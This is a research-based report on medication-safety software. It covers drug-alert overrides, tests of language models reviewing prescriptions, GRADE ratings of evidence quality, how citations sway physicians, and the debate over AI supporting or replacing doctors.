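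In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of alert overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3 percent to more than 90 percent. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* cites a 2017 analysis in which physicians overrode 68 percent of alerts, and 62 percent of those overrides were appropriate. By those figures, about a quarter of all alerts were overridden inappropriately. The estimates vary too widely for any single one to be of much use. Much of the variation is probably due to differences in which alerts each hospital switches on and how strictly the reviewers judge.

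Prescribers override even the most serious warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software graded as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88 percent of them, and when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent. Almost half of the alerts were for a single combination, a newer anticoagulant (such as apixaban) with a heparin-type injection. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, so software that looks back over too many days can flag drugs the patient never took together. The hospital's false alarms came partly from such broad time windows and partly from missing patient data, such as the QTc, a heart-tracing measurement that helps show whether a drug that can disturb the heart rhythm is dangerous for a particular patient.

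The typical false alarm is correct about the two drugs but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports the same pattern at another hospital. Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they start ignoring them all, including the rare one that matters.

There is little evidence that drug interaction alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change their decision. The odds of harmful interactions were 14 percent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 44 percent reduction to a 34 percent increase, so the studies neither establish nor rule out a benefit to patients.

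### What tiers and filters change

One response is to make alerts stricter for more severe problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule-based system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. A reminder only notified the physician, a warning required the physician to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and a mandatory-level alert blocked the prescription until the physician revised it. The share of flagged prescriptions that never went out was 1 percent for reminders, 54 percent for warnings and 97 percent for mandatory-level alerts.

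The hospital presumably reserved the higher levels for clearer errors, so the levels alone don't explain the difference. Still, alerts that require no response seem to have almost no effect. Responses also varied by type of error. Physicians heeded the alerts on 68 percent of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but on only 1.7 percent of those flagged because the drug didn't fit the diagnosis. They may have had good reasons for those drug choices that weren't in the record.

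Tang and colleagues also show how much the system's results depend on its rules. Early in 2024, the system found two to four wrong doses a month of mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. In April, pharmacists rewrote the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the system found 3,022. Children's prescriptions are very unlikely to have changed that much in a month. Physicians allowed 85 percent of the mometasone prescriptions flagged that year to be stopped, which suggests that the new rule was right and the old one had been missing thousands of errors.

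The other response is to filter alerts using facts about the patient. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* does this for drug interactions. For allergies, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes checking whether the patient has already received the drug. If a patient with a recorded opioid allergy has since taken the same opioid without trouble, the alert is probably false. A hospital can also turn off the pop-ups and let physicians run the check when they choose, but those who don't suspect a problem have little reason to do so.

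Filtering reduces the number of alerts, but it is less clear whether it makes prescribers heed the rest, because the 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after hospitals had cut their alerts substantially. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured patient outcomes.

### Language models on written cases

A language model can read the whole case, so in principle it could raise only the problems that matter for that patient. Ong and colleagues tested this on their 40 invented hospital cases, which covered 16 specialties and contained 91 errors. They tried five models and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51 percent of the errors in the selection round. Six pharmacists, four with five years' experience or less, then reviewed cases with and without the model.

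The pharmacists found 46 percent of the errors alone and 61 percent with the model. The differences between pharmacist, model and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the improvement could be due to chance. Of the errors capable of serious harm, the model alone caught 52 percent, and pharmacist and model together caught 66 percent. Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model's help (43 percent) than alone (52 percent), possibly because the model's dosing advice was out of date or followed another region's practice.

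Huang and colleagues break down performance more finely by type of error. In April 2026 they gave five public chatbots 100 prescriptions with 270 known problems, taken from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. Kimi found the most problems, at 70 percent, and ChatGPT the fewest, at 45 percent.

| Type of problem | Number | Average found by the five models | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form or route | 18 | 78% | 67% to 89% |
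| Contraindication | 44 | 68% | 52% to 82% |
| Wrong dose or directions | 94 | 64% | 45% to 79% |
| Duplicate drug | 12 | 63% | 50% to 75% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 33 | 47% | 30% to 73% |
| Wrong fluid for dilution | 26 | 45% | 27% to 58% |
| Drug doesn't fit the diagnosis | 41 | 41% | 17% to 59% |

The models missed about half of the drug interactions, which are the errors that a lookup table handles best. Qwen, the best model on interactions, was the worst at detecting that a drug didn't fit the diagnosis, so a good score on one check doesn't predict a good score on another. The main results also don't account for false alarms, so a model that flagged every line of every prescription could have scored well.

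Multiple-choice tests overstate the models' ability. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 pharmacists on questions from pharmacy textbooks. On questions with one correct option, the best model, Grok 4, scored 94 percent and the most senior pharmacists 90 percent. When they had to find and fix the problem without any options, the best model scored 0.43 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists 0.32. The marking was harsh, since an answer that put the error in the wrong category scored zero. But the pharmacists also did badly, so it would be unfair to compare the software with perfect human review.

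### Language models on real patient records

Real records are longer and messier than written cases. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,547 questions built from the hospital records of 584 patients. For each question, a model read the patient's history, results and earlier orders up to a certain moment, then tried to pick from a list the medicines and doses the doctors ordered next. The wrong options were drugs that would have suited a slightly different patient, such as a penicillin for a pneumonia patient who is allergic to it.

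None of the 16 models chose exactly the right set in even half of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, did so in 46 percent. Requiring an exact match is a strict standard, and what the doctors ordered was not always the only sensible choice. But some of the errors are hard to defend. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. It also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose creatinine was 2.3 mg/dL.

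Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a clinician judge a model's advice. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded records of 277 patients in northwest England and asked it to find medication problems and propose a remedy. The clinician found problems in 206 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of them, but also proposed the right remedy in only 71. It correctly found no problem in another 59 patients, so it was fully right in 47 percent of all cases and in about a third of the patients who had a problem.

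The perfect detection rate may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's answers while judging and may have leaned towards them. The model was also inconsistent. When Normand and colleagues reran it on patients it had initially passed, it flagged a problem 37 percent of the time. It scored lower for patients on 15 or more medicines, who most need a medication review, than for those on four or fewer.

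The most favorable result comes from a narrower task, reviewing outpatient prescriptions. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of which experts judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists caught 55 percent of the inappropriate prescriptions on their own and 98 percent with help from Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on the hospital's server. With the model, the average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. The model alone caught all 62 but raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these and accepted the other five, and they wrongly dismissed one real problem.

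These prescriptions had a median of two drugs each. Most of the errors were drugs that didn't fit the diagnosis, and none was a significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication. Neither the model nor the pharmacists had information on kidney function, allergies or earlier medicines. The study therefore shows that a model can help with simple prescriptions, but it is little evidence of whether one can help with prescriptions for a patient with heart failure and weak kidneys.

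False alarms would also be a bigger problem where errors are rarer. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions are wrong. A model that catches all 50 but flags a tenth of the 950 correct ones will raise 145 alerts, about two-thirds of them false. That many false alerts could cause alert fatigue again, even if the alerts are better written.

Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini (the "ChatGPT" in Huang and colleagues' results) date from 2024. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are from 2026, but their developers have since released stronger models. On Chen and colleagues' combined score, which penalizes both missed and wrong medicines, GPT-5 was 13 points better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5. Current models would probably beat most of the figures above, but they may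 have improved more on some checks than on others.

### Errors of knowledge, missing information and judgment

How much a better model would help depends on why the errors happen. Normand and colleagues traced 178 failures in their study, and only 25 were factual. For example, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three patients, taking it for an opioid, a calcium channel blocker and a product containing clopidogrel.

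The remedy for an error of knowledge is to look up the fact. In Liu and colleagues' study, the software matched each drug's code to its official package insert and gave the model the relevant text. The share of prescriptions whose review contained a false statement fell from 19.7 to 4.7 percent. But when Ong and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to reference documents, its accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that a search for similar text can return the wrong drug's page, whereas an exact match on a drug code can't.

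Missing information was a more common cause. In 42 patients, the model in Normand and colleagues' study recommended action when it should have sought more information first. For instance, it proposed a blood pressure drug based on clinic readings, without home or all-day measurements to confirm the diagnosis. The test design probably encouraged this, because the records contained no free-text notes and the model's instructions were to be decisive. A model with more medical knowledge would still lack information about what a patient buys at the pharmacy. The remedy is to connect the software to laboratory results and notes, and to let it answer that it needs a test or a conversation before it can advise.

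Sometimes the model overlooks a fact that is in the record, as it did with the heparin allergy. Chen and colleagues eliminated 85 percent of the allergy errors by repeating the allergy list at the end of the input. This fix is simple, but it leaves the other 15 percent, and a conventional allergy check would be safer.

Errors of judgment are the hardest to fix. The English study included a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease who had stopped aspirin, a statin and two heart medicines nine months earlier. The model treated all four as omissions and recommended restarting them, which the reviewing clinician considered inappropriate at her stage of life. In other patients it missed real omissions, such as the folic acid that should accompany methotrexate. It also recommended stopping amitriptyline at once in a 76-year-old who needed to come off it gradually. In cases like these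 the model had most of the relevant facts but weighed them badly, or chose the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it. Adding more reference text is unlikely to help much. Better models may well make fewer of these errors, but someone will still have to ask patients which risks they would accept.

The clinician judged that about 92 percent of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice unchecked. One failure, a recommendation to abruptly stop verapamil in a patient who needed it to control heart rate, could have caused severe harm.

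### Dividing the work

Fixed rules should handle any check with a definite answer in coded data, such as recorded allergies, duplicate drugs, listed interactions, overdue blood tests and dose limits that depend on age, weight or kidney function. The apixaban dose for a given patient shouldn't vary from one run of a program to the next, and a pharmacist can read a rule and correct it, as the mometasone case shows. Rules should also use any patient data that would show an alert is irrelevant. Software should give insistent warnings only when the error is clear, since prescribers have already learned to click through the rest.

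A language model is more useful for reading and drafting. It can search notes and letters for an old drug reaction, compare each medicine with the patient's diagnoses, point out a treatment that seems to be missing and list what to ask the patient. It can also explain why an interaction matters for this patient. Each finding should link to the record entry that supports it so a clinician can check it quickly. The fixed rules should check any dose the model proposes before anyone sees it.

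A combination of this kind has some early support. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) tested a system that joins a drug knowledge base to a language model. On 100 real inpatient records, a senior pharmacist working from memory found 46 percent of the errors with no false alarms, and rule-based software found 68 percent. The developers report that their system had the best balance of safety and efficiency, but the same pharmacist wrote the answer key using the system's knowledge base, which gives the system an advantage.

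A clinician should decide whenever two warnings conflict, as when a drug that protects the heart may harm the kidneys. A clinician should also decide whether to start or stop a long-term medicine, whether to change one that a specialist began, and how to treat a frail or dying patient, for whom the guideline's goal may be wrong. Cases with missing information should also go to a clinician, with the gap clearly marked, because a recommendation can look complete even when nobody has checked the patient's kidneys for months.

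## Judging the evidence behind a recommendation

A medicine can be safe for a patient's kidneys and compatible with their other drugs but still do them little good, because the research behind it is weak or the people studied were unlike the patient. Many AI tools for clinicians attach references to their advice, which helps a reviewer find the research, but the reviewer still has to judge it.

Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that a study-based estimate of a treatment's effect is close to the truth. It is separate from the size of the effect, so a large estimated benefit can still be uncertain if it is based on only a few dozen patients.

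### How GRADE rates certainty

More than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization and NICE, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, part of the handbook of Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

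Reviewers rate the body of evidence for each outcome, so a single treatment can have several ratings. In the handbook's example, there is high certainty that compression stockings prevent symptomless deep-vein clots on long flights, moderate certainty about their effect on surface-vein clots, and low certainty about their effect on swelling. An AI answer that describes a treatment as "supported by high-quality evidence" is therefore incomplete unless it names the outcome.

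The rating starts from the type of study. Evidence from a randomized trial starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in everything else. Evidence from observational studies starts at low because people who get the treatment usually differ in other ways from people who don't. The higher bleeding rate among aspirin users in the apixaban trial is observational evidence, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because aspirin use was not randomized. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a newer series of articles on the method, keeps the same starting levels. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomized studies, may start those studies at high, but they then normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization.

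Next, reviewers look for five kinds of problem. A serious one costs a level and a very serious one costs two.

| Reason to mark down | What the reviewer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | In the one usable trial of surgery for a slipped disc, the surgeon, who knew the treatment, rated the results |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ widely without explanation | Trials disagreed on how much probiotics shorten diarrhea in children on antibiotics |
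| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question | A trial measures cholesterol when the question is about heart attacks |
| Imprecision | Too few patients or events to pin down the effect | The trials of drug interaction alerts that Holbrook and colleagues reviewed could neither establish nor rule out a benefit to patients |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished | Fourteen small trials of flavonoids for hemorrhoids, with heavy industry involvement, all told enrolled 1,432 patients and showed large benefits |

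Reviewers can also raise their rating of evidence, mostly when it is observational. One reason is a large effect, roughly a doubling or halving of the risk, with no obvious bias to explain it. For example, cyclists who wear helmets have 69 percent lower odds of a head injury. Another reason is a dose-response pattern. Rofecoxib, a painkiller of the same type as celecoxib, raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about a third at doses below 25 mg and more than doubled it at higher doses.

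The last reason is that any likely bias would have pushed the result the other way. Phenformin, an older diabetes drug, causes lactic acidosis, so doctors suspected that metformin did too. Very large observational studies found no link, even though worried doctors would probably have over-reported cases. Schünemann and colleagues suggest that this could justify moderate or even high certainty that metformin doesn't cause lactic acidosis at normal doses. The finding doesn't apply to patients with failing kidneys.

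These steps leave room for judgment, so two careful reviewers can give ratings that differ by a level. The handbook recommends that two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on a rating. The method's advantage is that each reviewer has to give reasons, which a third person can check.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

Certainty about an effect isn't enough to decide what a patient should do. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, calls a recommendation strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, and conditional when the balance is less clear. Guideline panels also consider what patients value and, secondarily, matters such as cost and feasibility.

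A panel can therefore be highly certain of the evidence and still make a conditional recommendation. Suppose good trials showed that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes about as many serious bleeds. Doctors would know its effects well, but the choice would still depend on which of the two a patient fears more. Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are unusual, since panels should make them only in special circumstances.

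A reviewer can use the strength of a recommendation to judge how much the clinician needs to discuss the decision with the patient. If an AI summary states that "guidelines recommend" a drug but omits that the recommendation is conditional, the clinician may skip the discussion that the recommendation depends on.

### Whether the evidence applies to this patient

Applicability is how well the studies fit the patient at hand. In GRADE it comes under indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) compares the question with the studies on population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, a trial's patients may be younger, its dose higher, its comparison treatment out of date, or its follow-up too short.

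It would be easy to use this to dismiss almost any trial, because few patients look like the average participant. Guyatt and colleagues caution against that. Differences in age or comorbidity seldom change a treatment's relative effect, so they don't usually justify marking the evidence down. They matter more for the absolute effect:

absolute reduction in risk = risk without treatment × (1 − risk ratio)

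A drug with a risk ratio of 0.75 lowers an 80 percent risk to 60 percent, and a 20 percent risk to 15 percent. The relative reduction is the same, but the absolute reduction is four times as large for the higher-risk patients. The same applies to harms, so a drug that increases bleeding by half will cause more extra bleeds in people who already bleed easily.

Sometimes, though, the mismatch invalidates the advice. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The virus then changed, and in laboratory tests the antibodies no longer neutralized it well. The guideline panel concluded that the trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. An AI system that still cited those trials would have been using real, well-run and accurately reported studies to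 support a treatment that was very unlikely to work.

Patients' preferences can also limit how far a general rule applies. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) gives the example of a guideline that recommends a statin to patients whose risk of heart disease is above a fixed cutoff, such as 10 percent. The cutoff is a shortcut, and it may be wrong for an age group in which statins work differently or for someone who minds the side effects more than most people.

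### A well-cited recommendation for the wrong patient

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old man with atrial fibrillation has taken warfarin for eleven years. He is frail and takes nine medicines, but his INR, a blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is acting, has been steady. An AI system recommends switching him to apixaban, citing the European Society of Cardiology's guideline and the large trials behind it.

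The citation is accurate. *Hypertension, Atrial Fibrillation, and Orthostatic Hypotension in Older Adults* reports that the guideline recommends newer anticoagulants such as apixaban over warfarin and related drugs, except in patients with a mechanical heart valve or significant narrowing of the mitral valve, and this man has neither. The trials were randomized, but few of their participants were frail and elderly, according to *Antithrombotic management of patients with atrial fibrillation*, a 2020 Dutch review. The apixaban trials did include many people over 75, but results from fit 78-year-olds are a poor guide to how this man would respond.

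A later trial, FRAIL-AF, studied people much more like him. It randomly assigned 1,330 frail patients aged 75 or over (average age 83), who were taking warfarin-type drugs with INR monitoring, to stay on their drug or switch to a newer one. Those who switched had a 69 percent higher rate of significant bleeding (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 132 percent) and no fewer clots. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity* reports a number needed to harm of 17, or about six extra bleeds for every 100 patients who switched.

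This evidence also needs a rating, which starts at high certainty. But *Fragilidade e Fibrilação Atrial*, a Brazilian commentary, notes that the trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who had switched, which could have affected how they reported smaller bleeds. The investigators also stopped the trial early, after 163 bleeding events, because it had little chance of showing that switching was better. Reviewers often want about 400 events. Moderate certainty seems fair for newer anticoagulants as a group. For apixaban, the rating should probably be lower, because half of the patients who switched took rivaroxaban and only 17 percent took apixaban.

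However, *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a 2026 meta-analysis of four studies with 57,099 patients, found no significant difference in major bleeding. This somewhat weakens the case against switching, but it doesn't refute the trial's result. The meta-analysis included observational studies, the comparison counted only major bleeds, and the confidence interval extends to a 60 percent increase.

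The guideline contains a more relevant sentence than the one the AI relied on. *Atrial Fibrillation as a Geriatric Syndrome* reports that staying on a warfarin-type drug "may be considered" for patients aged 75 or over who are stable on it and take many medicines. The recommendation is weak, but he fits it exactly. A reviewer who opened the link and found the general preference would have confirmed the citation and missed this exception.

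The contrary evidence from FRAIL-AF is also limited. The trial didn't include people starting an anticoagulant for the first time, and its findings don't apply to patients with unstable INRs, for whom switching may be sensible. The trial is not a reason to take the woman with the sore knee off her apixaban.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about an AI's sources: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. The last covers two different judgments, so a reviewer of a prescription has four questions to ask:

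1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it good evidence?
4. Does it apply to this patient?

Software can usually check that a cited source exists by looking up the reference, but checking that the source supports the statement requires reading it. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the AI-written summaries at the top of the results with the pages they cited. They estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7 percent of the statements with a citation. For example, a summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of the cited pages contained that advice. Tools for clinicians may do better than a public search engine. But the study also found that a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. That lesson applies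 more generally, because a true statement can have the wrong citation and a faithful summary can repeat a page's mistake.

Physicians' impressions are a poor guide to the quality of sourcing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which AI had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, to three general-purpose models, and its lead was widest on source quality. But in the main analysis, the physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations. Physicians who did see citations had similar preferences, but OpenEvidence sent out the surveys, so an independent replication would be useful.

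The physicians also barely agreed on which answers were easier to verify. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect, their agreement was 9 for verifiability and between 23 and 38 for the other qualities. The median comparison took about two minutes, hardly enough time to open and read several papers.

The man on warfarin shows why the fourth question has to stand alone. His AI's citation passes the other three.

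### What citations do to physicians' decisions

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when physicians read an AI's sources before deciding. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then searches up to twice more if it hasn't found enough. A language model then answers from the retrieved passages and cites them.

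Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions in total. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. They were told to judge support separately from whether the answer seemed right.

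Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent unaided to 82.6 percent with CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. It also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, so it can't isolate what the citations contributed.

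An average like this can hide opposite habits, so Chanda and colleagues measured two reliance rates, using only decisions in which following CORA could change the outcome. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted correct advice:

decisions switched to CORA's answer ÷ decisions where the physician was first wrong and CORA was right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3 percent

Relative self-reliance is how often they resisted wrong advice:

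decisions where the physician kept the right answer ÷ decisions where the physician was first right and CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6 percent

Ideally, both rates would be 100 percent. A physician who copied every answer would score 100 and 0, so these physicians were clearly being somewhat selective. But the rates varied sharply with how they had judged the citations.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
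|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Those counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good and bad citations to answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have been readier to see support. Harder questions may also have produced both misleading passages and less confident physicians. Under GRADE, this comparison would start at low certainty and could be rated lower for imprecision, although the size of the difference counts in its favor. The comparison gives good reason to suspect that persuasive citations weaken physicians' resistance to errors, but the 57-point drop is not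 a reliable estimate.

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8 percent where they didn't. Because supported answers are usually right, the remaining errors are hard to catch. Chanda and colleagues think physicians are usually misled by a passage that covers the right disease or drug but lacks the fact the answer depends on. In clinical practice, a passage can also contain that fact but describe patients unlike the one being treated, a problem that exam questions with one correct option rarely test.

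### Satisfaction with badly sourced answers

Physicians can also be satisfied with an answer whose references are made up. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the unblinded stage, the physicians asked GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence about 25 real treatment dilemmas and rated the answers, knowing which model had written each. In the blinded stage, they submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated answers that researchers had prepared, three from the same models and one by a person working without AI.

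The median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). Blinded physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but not significantly higher overall. The equal medians don't rule out an effect of knowing the source, because the stages also used different dilemmas and had different people write the prompts.

The more troubling result is that satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality, even though about 65 percent of o1's references did not exist and OpenEvidence invented none. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias. They didn't measure whether the answers were clinically correct, so some of the badly referenced ones may have been good advice. The general-purpose models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones probably invent fewer references. But a hospital that chose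 a tool by asking its doctors whether they liked the answers could easily have chosen one that invented most of its references.

### What the screen should show besides a link

A link helps with the first of the four questions, and with the second if the reviewer has time to read. An interface for prescribing should do more of the work. Cochrane's summary tables are a good model, because they set out the patients studied, the absolute effect on each important outcome and the certainty, with reasons. For the man on warfarin, the screen might show this:

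| Item | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Supporting passage | The guideline's general preference for newer anticoagulants, beside its exception for stable older patients |
| Closest evidence | One randomized trial of 1,330 frail patients, average age 83, stable on warfarin-type drugs |
| Effect of switching | About 6 more significant bleeds per 100 patients over about a year, and no fewer clots |
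| Certainty | Moderate for bleeding, because the trial was open-label and had few events |
| Differences from this patient | Only 17% of those who switched took apixaban |
| Conflicting evidence | A meta-analysis found no significant difference in major bleeding |
| Strength of recommendation | Weak: staying on warfarin "may be considered" |
| To confirm | Recent INR results, kidney function, and what he wants |

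The wording of the advice should match the certainty of the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists GRADE's standard phrases: a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate and "may reduce" it at low, and at very low certainty its effects are "very uncertain". Here the screen would state that switching probably increases bleeding. The certainty rating should come from a published assessment or a named reviewer. If a language model makes up a "high certainty" label, it gives the physician another reassuring signal that no assessment supports.

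Each claim needs its own source, since a list of references at the end doesn't show which statement depends on which paper. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues for breaking long answers into single claims and tracing each one to its source. Software can first check whether the cited passage supports the claim, though it makes mistakes. The program that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human readers on 81 of 100 statements, and in most of the disagreements it missed support that the readers had found, so it is better suited to flagging claims than to blocking them.

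A tool should also report when its search has failed. CORA rated its evidence as sufficient for only 45 percent of the questions in its main question bank, and the physicians saw questions only from that group. In everyday use, a reviewer would need a plain notice that the search had found little, perhaps instead of an answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest such a warning. They also suggest a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and a required check before a physician changes an answer.

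These features need to be tested, because citations were also supposed to encourage checking. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, contradicts them, or is merely on topic, or with no evidence at all. The same design could test a fuller evidence panel by measuring how often physicians who see it keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

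## The argument that AI should support clinical decisions and not replace them

All of these checks assume that a physician makes the final decision, and two large American doctors' organizations want to keep it that way. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a society of internal medicine specialists, wrote in a policy paper that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" (ACP, 2024). In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA also prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it emphasizes AI's assistive role (*Augmented intelligence in medicine*).

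Neither organization sets out its reasoning step by step, but their statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A good decision depends on facts about the patient, and on the patient's values, that the AI system lacks.
2. A physician has this information or can get it.
3. A physician who reviews the AI's advice removes more errors than he or she adds.
4. Someone answerable has to make the decision.

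The AMA and the ACP both put most weight on knowledge of the patient. In the AMA's announcement, its chief executive, John Whyte, called for decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". An ethics paper that ACP (2026) announced in August says that AI should not replace independent recommendations "based on the patient's individual needs and values", as quoted by RheumNow, a rheumatology news site. The AMA also insists on accountability, and the ACP adds that physicians need to stay in practice so that they can decide on their own when the AI is unavailable.

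The claim about errors gets much less attention. The AMA's announcement calls for "meaningful physician oversight" but offers no evidence that oversight reduces errors. A reviewer can correct wrong answers but can also change right ones. The claim probably goes undefended because it seems obvious that a second reviewer should help.

AMA policy leaves some room for autonomous tools, including ones that prescribe. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, such tools must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and have auditable data on their safety and efficacy. It isn't clear how much direction this requires, such as whether a physician who switches on an insulin-dosing program and lets it adjust doses for a month is directing it.

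### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 the AMA's own journal, *JAMA*, published an essay that rejects the claim about errors outright. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who corrects it will tend to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

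The essay draws on studies published since January 2024 and some older ones. The table gives the main comparisons with physicians, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
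|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 159 simulated consultations with AMIE, a Google system | 85% rated favorably | 50% |
| Diagnosis | 377 complex cases given to OpenAI's o3 | 60% right at first guess | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases given to a Microsoft system | $2,396 per case, with about four times as many correct diagnoses | $2,963 per case |
| Treatment | The AMIE consultations | 90% appropriate | 37% |
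| Treatment | 461 real cases at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital | 77.1% optimal | 67.1% |
| Adjusting insulin | Randomized trial in type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days |

Some of these gaps would be smaller in practice. In the Microsoft comparison, for example, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

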